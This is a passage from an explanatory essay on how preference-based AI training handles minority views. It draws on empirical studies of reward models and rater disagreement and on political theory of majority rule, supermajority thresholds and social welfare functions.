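The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. Including those choices moved people's scores toward self-expression, although a substantial part of each country's sample stayed on the survival side. The 41% describes which values the models cover, not the share of people who are satisfied with the models' answers.

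Automatic judges also match human ratings less closely when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated at 0.43 with human ratings across all responses, but at only 0.28 on those where people disagreed most. Some decline is inevitable, since an average of conflicting ratings is a poor target for any judge.

The same work's broader claim, that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended prompts, is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, though some remains after accounting for this. Their criticism concerns similarity between texts, so it does not directly affect Meta's comparison with people's values.

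### How much of this comes from majority weighting?

A model can fit a group badly even if nobody has outvoted that group. One possible cause is the pretrained model the developer starts from. To isolate this cause, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only whether they started from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then used each model to score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships.

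In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that still did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the preference data were the same, so the raters' votes cannot have caused the gap.

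The candidate responses are another cause, because raters can only choose from what they see. In the Meta study, when a model generated four responses in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. To test the consequences, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o choose among responses to PRISM prompts according to one fixed value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. A single judge made all the choices, so there was no majority in these data. Yet when the candidates were generated in the ordinary way, even by 21 different models, the tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time.

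They then asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". Traditional values now appeared in 60% of the sets, and training on such candidates raised the win rates to about 70–90%. Better aggregation could not have achieved this with the original candidates, because they contained too little relevant variation for any method to learn from.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied the effects of rater identity and label handling separately in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed on 85% of the items, a far higher rate than in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, partly because any difference on a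 five-point scale counted as disagreement.

The researchers then tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on ratings from liberal and White participants improved on emotional awareness by about five percentage points more than those tuned on ratings from conservative and Black participants, respectively. Models tuned on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 points more than those tuned on men's. Group size cannot explain these differences, so the choice of raters can change a model's scores by a few points.

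Another part of the experiment did change the aggregation rule. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. This is the most direct evidence from real raters that majority labels change a finished model, but keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many training records, because each item had about three raters. In addition, an AI model scored the toxicity, so the result doesn't show whether the outvoted raters liked the finished model any better.

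Rating scales and instructions also matter. Ali and colleagues found that five-point scales reduced toxicity by about 22% more than a choice between two options. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so an apparent conflict of values may only reflect a vague instruction. None of these studies gave comparable raters different definitions, so they do not show how much vague instructions contribute to disagreement. The clearest evidence that pooling itself harms minorities still comes from simulated and controlled settings, and the size of the loss among real raters is poorly known.

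### When is a minority label a mistake?

Some researchers would regard part of this loss as an improvement. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose Adaptive-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization for image generators that gives less weight to what they call minority samples. They attribute such samples both to rater error and to valid but unusual tastes. Random errors, which they introduced by flipping 20% of the labels in a large data set, lowered a standard measure of image quality from 0.16 to 0.00, erasing about half of the gain from training.

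The method does not need to know who the raters are. During training it keeps several snapshots of the model. For each recorded choice, let ℓ be how much more strongly a snapshot favors the recorded winner over the loser than the starting model did. Write σ for the logistic function and ρ for a scaling constant. The suspicion score is then

u = (variance of ℓ across snapshots) × (1 − average of σ(ρ × ℓ))

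and the record receives the weight 1/(1 + k × u), where k is a positive constant. A second adjustment pushes the model to be more confident about records with low scores. The reasoning is that a model learns the most common patterns first. If it keeps contradicting a record, or wavers over it, that record is probably out of line with the rest.

But a sincere minority view also disagrees with the rest. Take the 70 raters who choose the care home (A) and the 30 who choose taking the parent in (B). Suppose σ(ρ × ℓ) averages 0.7 over the records in which A won. It then averages 0.3 over the records in which B won, because only the sign of ℓ changes. The variance is the same for both, so the suspicion score is more than twice as high for every choice of B as for a choice of A. If k times the variance equals 1, the weights are 0.77 for A and 0.59 for B. Group N's share of the total weight falls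 from 30% to about 25%, even if all its members judged carefully.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked 25 people to compare two illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left one, but the data set records the right one as the winner. The method is designed to discount such a label, even though seven of the 25 agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that randomly flipped labels differ from real minority labels. Random flips follow no pattern, while people who share a taste tend to make the same choices. The researchers also measure quality largely with models fitted to pooled human judgments, and these models favor images that the majority likes.

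Oh and colleagues apply a similar idea to language. They argue that the more strongly a general reward model opposes a rater's choice, the more likely that choice is to be noise. When they gave such choices less weight and changed nothing else, average accuracy over the seven countries fell from 62.1% to 61.1%. Accuracy on the choices that set a country apart from the general model fell from 27% to 18%. The researchers do not regard a high score on those choices as good in itself, because it could mean that the model has become biased. Combining the weights with a filter that removed choices the general model already predicted raised accuracy to 63.4% overall and 29% on the distinctive choices.

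Asking people the same question again tests whether their preferences are stable, without relying on what others think. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, but only 59% of the time when they had first called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single weak preference is poor evidence of a minority view.

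Ghafouri and colleagues found extreme cases in PRISM, including a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no real opinion. That share applies only to raters who had already contradicted themselves. In a second data set, 71% of the ratings people gave to differently worded versions of the same request were within 15 points of each other.

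A developer can weight raters by how consistently they answer repeated questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of preferences about robot behavior, did this by having every participant judge the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time. A member of group N who chooses B every time keeps full weight under this rule.

Even removing inconsistent raters can favor one side. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters judged content to be less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65, so removing them makes the overall verdict stricter. Repeating questions also can't show that two people understand "helpful" differently, since each may apply their own definition consistently. Written explanations can help reveal such differences, and Community Alignment, the preference data set that Meta built after its survey, includes them for 44% of its comparisons.

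Agreement within a group also suggests that a minority rating reflects a real view, because careless ratings should not correlate with raters' backgrounds. But people from different groups can hold the same minority view, and members of a group can share a misunderstanding.

### Do demographics predict what a person prefers?

Demographic traits, taken one at a time, only weakly predict how a person will rate a response. Ali and colleagues found clear average differences between groups. In their statistical model, men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' emotional awareness ratings were 44% higher than White participants'. (Percentages from this kind of model usually describe odds, not points on the scale.) Yet people in the same group often disagreed. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from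 0.33 to 0.44. A real difference between two group averages can therefore reveal little about any one member's ratings.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Orlikowski and colleagues sorted raters by a single attribute, such as age, and trained part of a model separately for each category. This predicted raters' labels no better than sorting them into random groups. The 2026 paper found that combinations of attributes help substantially, so the earlier result does not show that background is irrelevant. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found demographics less useful than knowing which individual made a judgment.

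A developer who balances the rater pool by age, gender and ethnicity can therefore correct some average differences between groups and still miss most of the people who disagree with their own group. Some public data sets record which rater made each comparison, so a developer can look for these people. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Anthropic's older, widely used data set on helpfulness and harmlessness contains about 169,000 comparisons but does not record who made each one.

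## Which minority views should be protected, and why?

Even if a developer could identify every sincere minority view in its preference data, it would still have to decide which ones should change the model's behavior. Being outvoted is not in itself unjust, and there are good arguments for letting the majority win.

### The case for majority rule

The best-known formal argument comes from the mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Suppose a group has to choose between two options and each member votes for one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the four conditions that May placed on the voting rule:

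- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: gaining votes never hurts an option, and a single vote that changes sides breaks a tie.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets all four conditions. Giving some voters more weight breaks anonymity, and requiring two thirds of the votes for one option, with the other as the default, breaks neutrality.

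The theorem supports pooled training less than it might seem, because the starting policy can also break neutrality. If the starting policy favors B nine to one and the penalty weight is 1, support from 70% of raters gives A only 21% of the answers, while the same support would give B 95%. The theorem also assumes that the group must choose one option or declare a tie, but a model can give different answers on different occasions or include both views in one answer.

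A less technical argument starts from equal respect. When people share their lives but disagree about how to arrange them, each in effect claims a right to decide for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* summarizes the philosopher Peter Singer's view that giving each person an equal say is a fair compromise between these claims. Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. If each person is equally likely to favor either option, and every decision matters equally to everyone, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way.

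Procedures other than majority rule can also show equal respect, however. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a procedure in which a single selected vote decides the outcome, and calls it democratic and egalitarian. If that vote were drawn at random from the example's 100 raters, the care home would win 70% of the time and taking the parent in would win 30%. A policy that starts out evenly split between the two answers and has a penalty weight of 1 gives them in the same proportions.

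On questions with a correct answer, a majority can also be more reliable than its individual members, as Nicolas de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, as with a common misconception, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem does not apply if there is no independent fact about whether this family should take the parent in.

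### Why protect a view that lost the vote?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that suppressing an opinion harms the people who reject it as well as those who hold it. The opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it lose sight of the reasons for their own beliefs. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Mill calls such coercion "as noxious, or more noxious" when public opinion supports it than when public opinion opposes it.

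Mill's reasons for wanting people to hear dissent apply to a shared model to the extent that people form their opinions by asking it. His case against coercion does not apply directly, because a model that always recommends the care home does not stop anyone from arguing the opposite elsewhere. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The result suggests that models can reduce the range of positions people argue for, although a neutral essay doesn't take the majority's side.

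Mill's argument covers only opinions that could be true or partly true. It doesn't protect a preference for shorter answers, and matters of style accounted for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But it applies however few people hold an opinion, since one rater in a thousand may have noticed something that everyone else missed.

In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, the legal scholar Lani Guinier argues that majority rule becomes a problem when the same people lose every time. As a civil rights lawyer in the 1980s, she challenged the election rules of Phillips County, Arkansas, where Black residents made up 53% of the population but 44% of the electorate. If no candidate for county-wide office won a majority, the race went to a runoff. Voting followed racial lines so closely that a Black candidate could lead a divided field with 44% of the vote and then lose the runoff to a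 single white opponent. No Black candidate had won a county-wide election there in the twentieth century.

In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier accepts majority rule where majorities change, because a majority that may lose members and become the minority next time has a reason to treat the current minority fairly. A permanent majority has no such reason, so she proposes taking turns. When she showed her four-year-old son a picture of six children choosing a game, with four wanting tag and two wanting hide-and-seek, he said they would play both, tag first.

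The philosopher Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a persistent minority can suffer even under a well-meaning majority, because the two groups may disagree about what counts as good treatment. Christiano holds that people have an interest in correcting for other people's biases and in shaping a world that makes sense to them. When a group always loses, its members can do neither. Their society is then publicly treating them as inferiors, which undermines the authority of majority decisions over them. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh likewise argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality because it ignores the power that comes from numbers.

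These arguments apply less strongly to a chatbot than to a state, because nobody has to follow a model's advice and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor. But switching helps little if the competitors lean the same way, as the 21 models in Meta's survey mostly did. The arguments also apply only to people who lose repeatedly, not to a rater who dislikes bulleted lists but usually gets the answers they want.

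Guinier, in *Minority Goal Must Be Equality in Fact*, wants disadvantaged and stigmatized groups to have "a fair chance to have their policy preferences satisfied". A fair chance doesn't guarantee a win, and some proposals lose repeatedly because they are bad. If a minority constantly loses, that is a reason to look at what it wanted, but not proof that it should have won.

Some minorities can instead claim that the decision matters more to them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) define a voter's stake as the difference in utility between the outcome the voter prefers and the other one. They show that total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In the earlier example where members of N cared more than members of M, B would win under this weighting.

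It is harder to say who has a stake in a model's answer. The care home decision belongs to the user's family, and the parent may have the most to lose, but the votes come from raters who will probably never meet them. In other cases some raters clearly have more at stake, such as speakers of a dialect when raters judge how the model responds to it. Strong feelings are a poor guide to who has a stake, because a rater can feel strongly about how strangers look after their parents. And if raters were given more weight for saying they cared, they would all have a reason to say so.

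Guinier's *Tests of Political Fairness* recommends cumulative voting, which limits such exaggeration. Each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and may concentrate them on one candidate, which leaves fewer for the others. With five seats, the 30 members of group N can guarantee themselves a seat by putting all 150 of their votes on one candidate. The 70 members of group M have 350 votes, enough to give five candidates only 70 each. A developer could similarly give raters a fixed number of votes to distribute across a batch of prompts, though the raters would need to see the whole batch first.

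### Does retraining replace the next election?

Guinier's defense of ordinary majority rule depends on the losers having a chance to win later. After an election, they can campaign, win over some of the majority and run again. Developers also retrain and replace their models, but they decide when to do it and which prompts raters see. Raters judge pairs of responses separately and usually don't know how the others chose, so the losing side has no obvious way to persuade them. A rater in the majority also has no reason to hold back for fear of losing the next round.

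Even a complete reversal of opinion may not reverse the model's behavior. Suppose tuning at a low penalty weight has produced a model that hardly ever answers B, and the developer uses that model as the next starting policy. If the raters now split 70–30 in favor of B and the penalty weight stays the same, the new round of tuning exactly cancels the old one, and the model gives A and B equally often. The same thing happens if the developer returns to the original, evenly balanced starting policy but adds the new comparisons to an equal number of old ones, because the pooled data are then split 50–50. B gets the lead that A had only if the developer starts from the original policy and uses the new comparisons alone.

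B also has to appear among the candidate responses, and Meta's study showed that ordinary sampling often leaves out traditional values. A model that almost never answers B will almost never generate it for comparison, so B is like a party left off the ballot after a bad loss. Retraining can reasonably substitute for an election only if the developer deliberately puts losing views back among the candidates and asks people again.

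### Is it enough that a view is available on request?

A minority view that is not the model's default may still be available to anyone who asks. This helps users who already believe that families should care for their parents, because they can ask how to do it. It does little for a family that is still undecided, or for Mill's aim of presenting views to people who do not hold them.

The version that users get on request must also be accurate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the term "steerable pluralism" for a model's ability to answer faithfully from a stated perspective. They warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes instead of the preferences people in that group have expressed. Elle found that naming a group hardly improved reward models' fit to it, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

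A setting that the user changes once is probably enough to protect minority preferences about tone, length and format. The economist Amartya Sen argued that each person should have the final say on some personal matters, which is also a reason to leave these choices to the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of which side a person sleeps on. A setting is less adequate for contested advice, because the default may determine which options a user considers at all.

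### Errors of fact and views that harm others

Suppose 30 out of 100 raters prefer an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the model should not give that answer even 30% of the time. The same would be true if 70 raters preferred it. Mill's argument still gives the model a reason to explain the belief and why it is mistaken.

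Many disputes involve both facts and values. Members of N might favor B partly because they believe old people live longer with their families than in care homes. Research could refute that belief, but not settle how much adult children owe their parents. If the studies conflict, somebody has to decide whether the model should call the belief an error, an open question or one side's opinion, and the decision will favor one of the groups.

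Protection for minority views also needs a limit where acting on them could harm others. An adult who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds mainly risks their own life, and a model could help that person write down the refusal while stating the medical risk. A parent who wants to keep a transfusion from a five-year-old may hold the same belief, but the child could die. Many people would accept the first request and reject the second. A sixteen-year-old patient falls in between, and counting how many raters share the belief does not help decide where to set the limit.

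*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes letting style and level of detail vary freely between users, and letting answers on value-laden topics vary subject to safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties would have to be the same for everyone. As the transfusion case shows, someone must still decide which category a request belongs in.

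Christiano argues that a democracy may not vote away some members' equal rights, because its authority depends on treating people as equals. By the same reasoning, a developer should not train a model to make jokes that demean a group, even if 70% of raters enjoy them.

### Who should draw the line?

At present the developer usually decides which minority views to protect, because a model has to answer before anyone else has settled the question. A developer knows its model and can act quickly, but it also has a product to sell. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to judges, who also have to decide cases that no rule was written for. When several decisions fit the existing rules, the choice depends on values, and Caputo asks whose values those should be and how to keep powerful decision-makers answerable to the public.

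Another option is to let the public help set the limits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that open deliberation, with a way to contest the results, can make the limits legitimate, much as legal systems establish rules among people who disagree. But a majority of the participants could then set the limits that are supposed to restrain majorities. People may also disagree about how to deliberate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that settling each such dispute by another vote could lead to an infinite regress.

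An outside body, such as an independent auditor or a court, does not need to please the majority of users, but it may still side against a minority. By Guinier's account, her team proved every factor the court was legally required to consider in Phillips County, but lost because the judge reasoned that challenging the majority requirement meant challenging democracy.

A developer could combine all three approaches by consulting the public on the principles, publishing the limits it adopts and letting outsiders check the model against them. Publication matters most, because people cannot contest a limit they don't know about.

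### Veto, share and visibility

People who agree that group N deserves protection may still want different things for it.

A veto lets a minority block an answer that it cannot accept. N could block the care home recommendation, A, which only 10% of its members approve of. If M had the same power, it could block B, leaving C, the comparison of options. A veto makes most sense where a group has a lot to lose. It also requires a way to distinguish what people cannot accept from what they merely dislike, since 40% of each group disapproves of C.

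A share means that some outcomes follow the minority's preference. The model could answer B 30% of the time, or it could follow N's preference on 30% of questions, which is closer to Guinier's idea of taking turns. Her argument and Christiano's mainly support a share of this kind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill asks for less than a share. He wants a minority to have representatives in proportion to its numbers, but expects the majority's representatives to outvote them.

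Wu and Bodhwani use the term "distributional pluralism" for matching how often people in a population give each answer, and they show that a match for the whole population can hide errors about groups within it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population.

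Visibility means that the model's answers present the minority's view and the reasons for it, even when they recommend something else. Mill's argument in *On Liberty* most directly supports this protection. Wu and Bodhwani call a related goal "Overton pluralism", which means covering the range of views people hold. Of the 29 papers they could classify by both objective and population, only four pursued it.

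A minority can have one of these protections without the others. If the model always recommends the care home but also explains the case for taking the parent in, N has visibility but no share. If it recommends the care home in 70% of conversations and in the other 30% recommends taking the parent in, never mentioning the alternative, N has its share, but most users never see its view. If N vetoes A, M vetoes B and the model then declines to answer, N's veto has worked, but N has neither a share nor visibility.

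## Do supermajority and consensus rules protect minorities?

A supermajority rule is the most familiar way to give a minority a veto. It adopts an option only if its support reaches a threshold above one half, such as two thirds. Any large enough bloc has a veto, so the developer does not have to decide in advance which minority deserves one.

### How large must a blocking minority be?

Let q be the threshold and m the share of the pool that belongs to a bloc. If everyone in the bloc withholds support and everyone else gives it, an option has support of 1 − m. The bloc can therefore block the option alone only if 1 − m is less than q, or in other words if

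m > 1 − q

In a pool of 100 raters this gives:

| Threshold | Smallest bloc that can block alone | Can the 30 members of N? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | No |
| Two thirds | 34 | No |
| 70% | 31 | No |
| 75% | 26 | Yes |
| 90% | 11 | Yes |

Group N needs a threshold above 70% to block a decision, and a group that makes up 5% of the pool would need one above 95%. Any other 30 raters would gain the same power to block as N, whether or not they had a good claim to it.

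In the running example, 66% of the pool approves of A (the care home), 32% of B (taking the parent in) and 60% of C (comparing the options). At a two-thirds threshold nothing passes, though A misses by less than one point. N did not block A alone, since the 34% of the pool that does not approve of A is made up of 27 points from N and seven from M. If those members of M had approved, A would have passed with 73%, against the wishes of nine tenths of N.

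At a threshold of 60%, both A and C pass, and A still ranks first. Between 60% and 66%, only A passes. So no threshold selects C, although it is the only response that most people in both groups approve of. A threshold removes the least popular options without reordering the rest, so it cannot exclude A without also excluding C. If both are excluded, whether N is better off depends on what the model does instead.

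### How high should the threshold be?

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) compare voting rules by the costs each participant faces. External costs come from what other people do, including decisions they impose, and decision-making costs come from taking part in the decision. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* explains that both depend on the share of the group that has to agree. As that share rises, it becomes harder to impose a decision on anyone, but reaching a decision takes longer and each holdout has more power. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, argues that decision-making costs are the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

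A simple formula makes the trade-off concrete. (The shapes of the curves are invented.) Let the external cost be a × (1 − q)² and the decision-making cost be b × q². Their sum is lowest at

q = a / (a + b)

The best threshold is one half if a and b are equal, two thirds if a is twice b, and 90% if a is nine times b. On this view, a developer could reasonably let a bare majority decide how many headings an answer has but require much broader support before the model takes a side on religion.

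The formula gives everyone the same threshold only if they all expect to be outvoted about equally often. Members of a persistent minority know they will lose more often, so their a is larger and they would choose a higher threshold. Decision-making costs also take a different form in training, because raters do not negotiate with one another. A higher threshold leaves more prompts without a verdict, and the developer then has to write new candidate responses or do without verdicts on those prompts.

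Thresholds can also prevent votes from going in circles. But Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) point out in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that if people's preferences can take any form, cycles are possible under any threshold short of 100%. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so even a two-thirds rule gives no stable winner. With ten responses and ten groups arranged the same way, each response loses to another by 90% to 10%.

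Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) prove that requiring a 64% majority eliminates voting cycles under two restrictions, one on individual preferences and one on their distribution. In the simplest case, each person has an ideal answer in a space of possible answers and prefers whatever lies closer to it, and these ideal answers must not cluster into separate camps. Their follow-up, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), generalizes the conditions and shows that, when they hold, no alternative can beat the mean voter's favorite outcome under a 64% rule.

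The number comes from a geometric argument. If somebody proposes moving away from the mean in some direction, everyone who would gain lies on that side of a line (or plane) through the mean. When the logarithm of the population's density is concave, which rules out separate camps, neither side can hold more than 1 − 1/e of the people, about 63.2%, however many dimensions the space has.

A mean would be good for minorities, since it moves when they move. If the ideal answer is 0 for all 70 members of M and 10 for all 30 members of N, the median is 0, just as it would be without N, while the mean is 3. But the theorem doesn't cover a pool split into two camps like this one. All 70 members of M would vote to move from 3 toward 0, and their 70% exceeds the 64% threshold. The result is therefore most useful for matters such as length and tone, where preferences may spread out around a center,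 and least useful where a persistent minority faces a solid majority.

### Protection for whoever likes the status quo

A veto helps a minority only when it wants to block a change. Suppose the model already recommends care homes and N wants to change that. Under majority rule, N's 30 members need 21 allies from M. At a two-thirds threshold they need 37, which is more than half of M, and at 75% they need 45.

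McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system because it makes an unfavorable outcome easiest to overturn. Any coalition large enough to overturn an outcome under a high threshold can also do so under a lower one. Raising the threshold can therefore add outcomes that a person is stuck with, but it cannot remove any.

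Intermediate thresholds can be especially bad for small groups. Suppose eight people vote in groups of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the pair is as useful an ally as either larger group. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it without the pair. The pair can't block a proposal alone or pass one with only one larger group. If it needs seven, the pair can block it, but this helps them only if they prefer the status quo.

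McGann's argument is less reassuring for raters than for members of a parliament. In a parliament, an excluded party can break up the governing coalition by offering one of the coalition's members a better deal. Raters judge responses separately and have no deals to offer, and a persistent minority by definition does not find allies. The argument is a good reason to doubt that supermajority rules protect such a minority, but not much reason to think that majority rule would do better.

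The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg (2014) also argues in *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* that the minority that gains a veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable, and that any particular threshold is arbitrary. A failed vote can make the status quo appear to have consensus support. If A falls short of a two-thirds threshold and the model keeps recommending B, B may appear to be the settled answer even though 68% of the pool does not approve of it.

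Schwartzberg does not think bare majorities are safe either. Her book, *Counting the Many*, opens with a gay couple in California who lose the right to marry through a swift majority vote. She also grants that some bias toward the status quo is valuable, because people need to know what to expect. She would keep majority rule but require public deliberation and delays. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that delays favor the status quo too. A developer could build in such a delay by requiring the same majority in two rounds of rating several months apart. That would screen out careless ratings and passing moods, but 70 raters who consistently prefer A would win both rounds.

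### What happens when nothing passes?

In a constitution, the default is usually the existing law. In training it is less obvious, and the developer has at least three choices.

One default is to discard any comparison that misses the threshold. Suppose the less popular response gets 30%, 40% and 45% of the choices in three comparisons. A two-thirds threshold keeps only the first, so the dissenters' average share falls from about 38% to 30%. Because the developer discards the comparisons in which dissenters came closest to winning, this default tends to favor majorities that are large on some questions and narrow on others.

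A supermajority threshold can also have the opposite effect. In the rankings used earlier to explain the Borda count, 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, 85 prefer C to B, and 55 prefer A to C. A two-thirds threshold discards only the comparison between A and C. A reward model fitted to the individual choices in the other two comparisons scores A about 0.85 above B and C about 1.73 above B, so C ranks first even though most raters prefer A to C.

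The reward model still scores both responses in a discarded comparison by extrapolating from other pairs, so discarding the comparison does not make the model neutral about it. The gap between the scores can be large, as it was for contested pairs in HelpSteer2.

Another default is to keep the starting model's behavior. If the developer rewards A and B equally whenever neither passes, tuning doesn't change their odds. A starting model that answers B nine times in ten will keep doing so, which suits N. If it answers A nine times in ten, N can block the majority's verdict and still get A nine times in ten. The starting behavior comes from pretraining text, example answers and any earlier rounds of tuning. The models in Meta's survey rarely expressed traditional values, so people who hold those values would often use their veto and still get answers that reflect someone else's view.

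The developer can also write a rule for contested questions, for example that the model should compare the options. That rule gives C, which treats M and N most evenly of the three defaults here, since 60% of each group approves. But C missed the two-thirds threshold by more than A did, so the developer has chosen an answer without the broad support that the threshold was supposed to require. A different developer might have the model decline to answer, or fall back on a company policy that happens to match one group's view. In this case, the content of the default protects N, and the threshold only determines how often the model uses that default.

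### Setting a threshold for goals instead of answers

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, applied a supermajority threshold to real public opinion about how a model should handle mental health questions. They consulted seven mental health experts and about 600 people chosen to represent the American public. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that about 300 of the participants broadly agreed on. The experts revised the drafts, and about 300 participants then voted on them. They kept an objective only if it was supported by more than 75% of voters overall and more than 66% in every segment defined by traits such as age, religion and political party.

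The second requirement gives small groups much more power than a threshold for the whole pool does. If N were one of the segments, 11 of its 30 members could block an objective on their own. The requirement is also hard to meet, and C would fail it with 60% support in each group.

Even so, the final sets of objectives had the support of 96–98% of the public, and at least 92% of every segment. An earlier process, in which people voted on a policy for model behavior, had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people were asked only about goals and values, while experts predicted which behavior would achieve them, so disagreements about facts no longer got in the way.

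This division of labor is sensible when people share a goal but differ about how to reach it. It works less well for the care home question. Nearly everyone in M and N could agree that the parent should be safe and not lonely, but that doesn't settle whether a daughter should give up her job. In this design, an expert would have to write that rule. The experts wrote between nine and 27 rules per domain, and the public did not vote on them. Konya and colleagues leave the conflicting parts of public opinion to future work.

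OpenAI made a similar choice in its August 2025 study of public views on the Model Spec, where it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" when proposing changes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to a series of prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with the model clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposed changes and rejected or deferred others. OpenAI left disagreement among the participants to future research, though it acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

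The study set no numerical threshold, but as with a constitution, the Spec stayed the same by default where the crowd did not share a preference. That favors people who already agreed with the Spec. An average agreement of 80% is not enough to identify them, because M could agree with the ranking 90% of the time and N only 57%, and the average would still be 80%. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since participants judged single prompts and could not see wider risks such as political manipulation at scale. This supports keeping some rules that most people dislike, but not ignoring the questions on which people are split.

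### Writing a statement that a divided group will endorse

A threshold can only accept or reject existing options, but a language model can also write new ones. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to do this for groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, and the model generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. Unlike a pooled reward model, the reward model in this study scored each candidate separately for every member, using that person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree.

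A social welfare function combined the individual scores, and the candidate with the highest result won. With u(i) for person i's predicted agreement and n for the number of people, the function is

W = [(1/n) × sum over people of u(i)^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

The number α sets how much inequality counts against a candidate. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it becomes the score of the least satisfied person. Treating the approval rates in the running example as each member's predicted agreement gives:

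| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| No limit (least satisfied) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

C overtakes A once α passes about 0.37. A welfare function can therefore choose the compromise, which no threshold on total approval could do.

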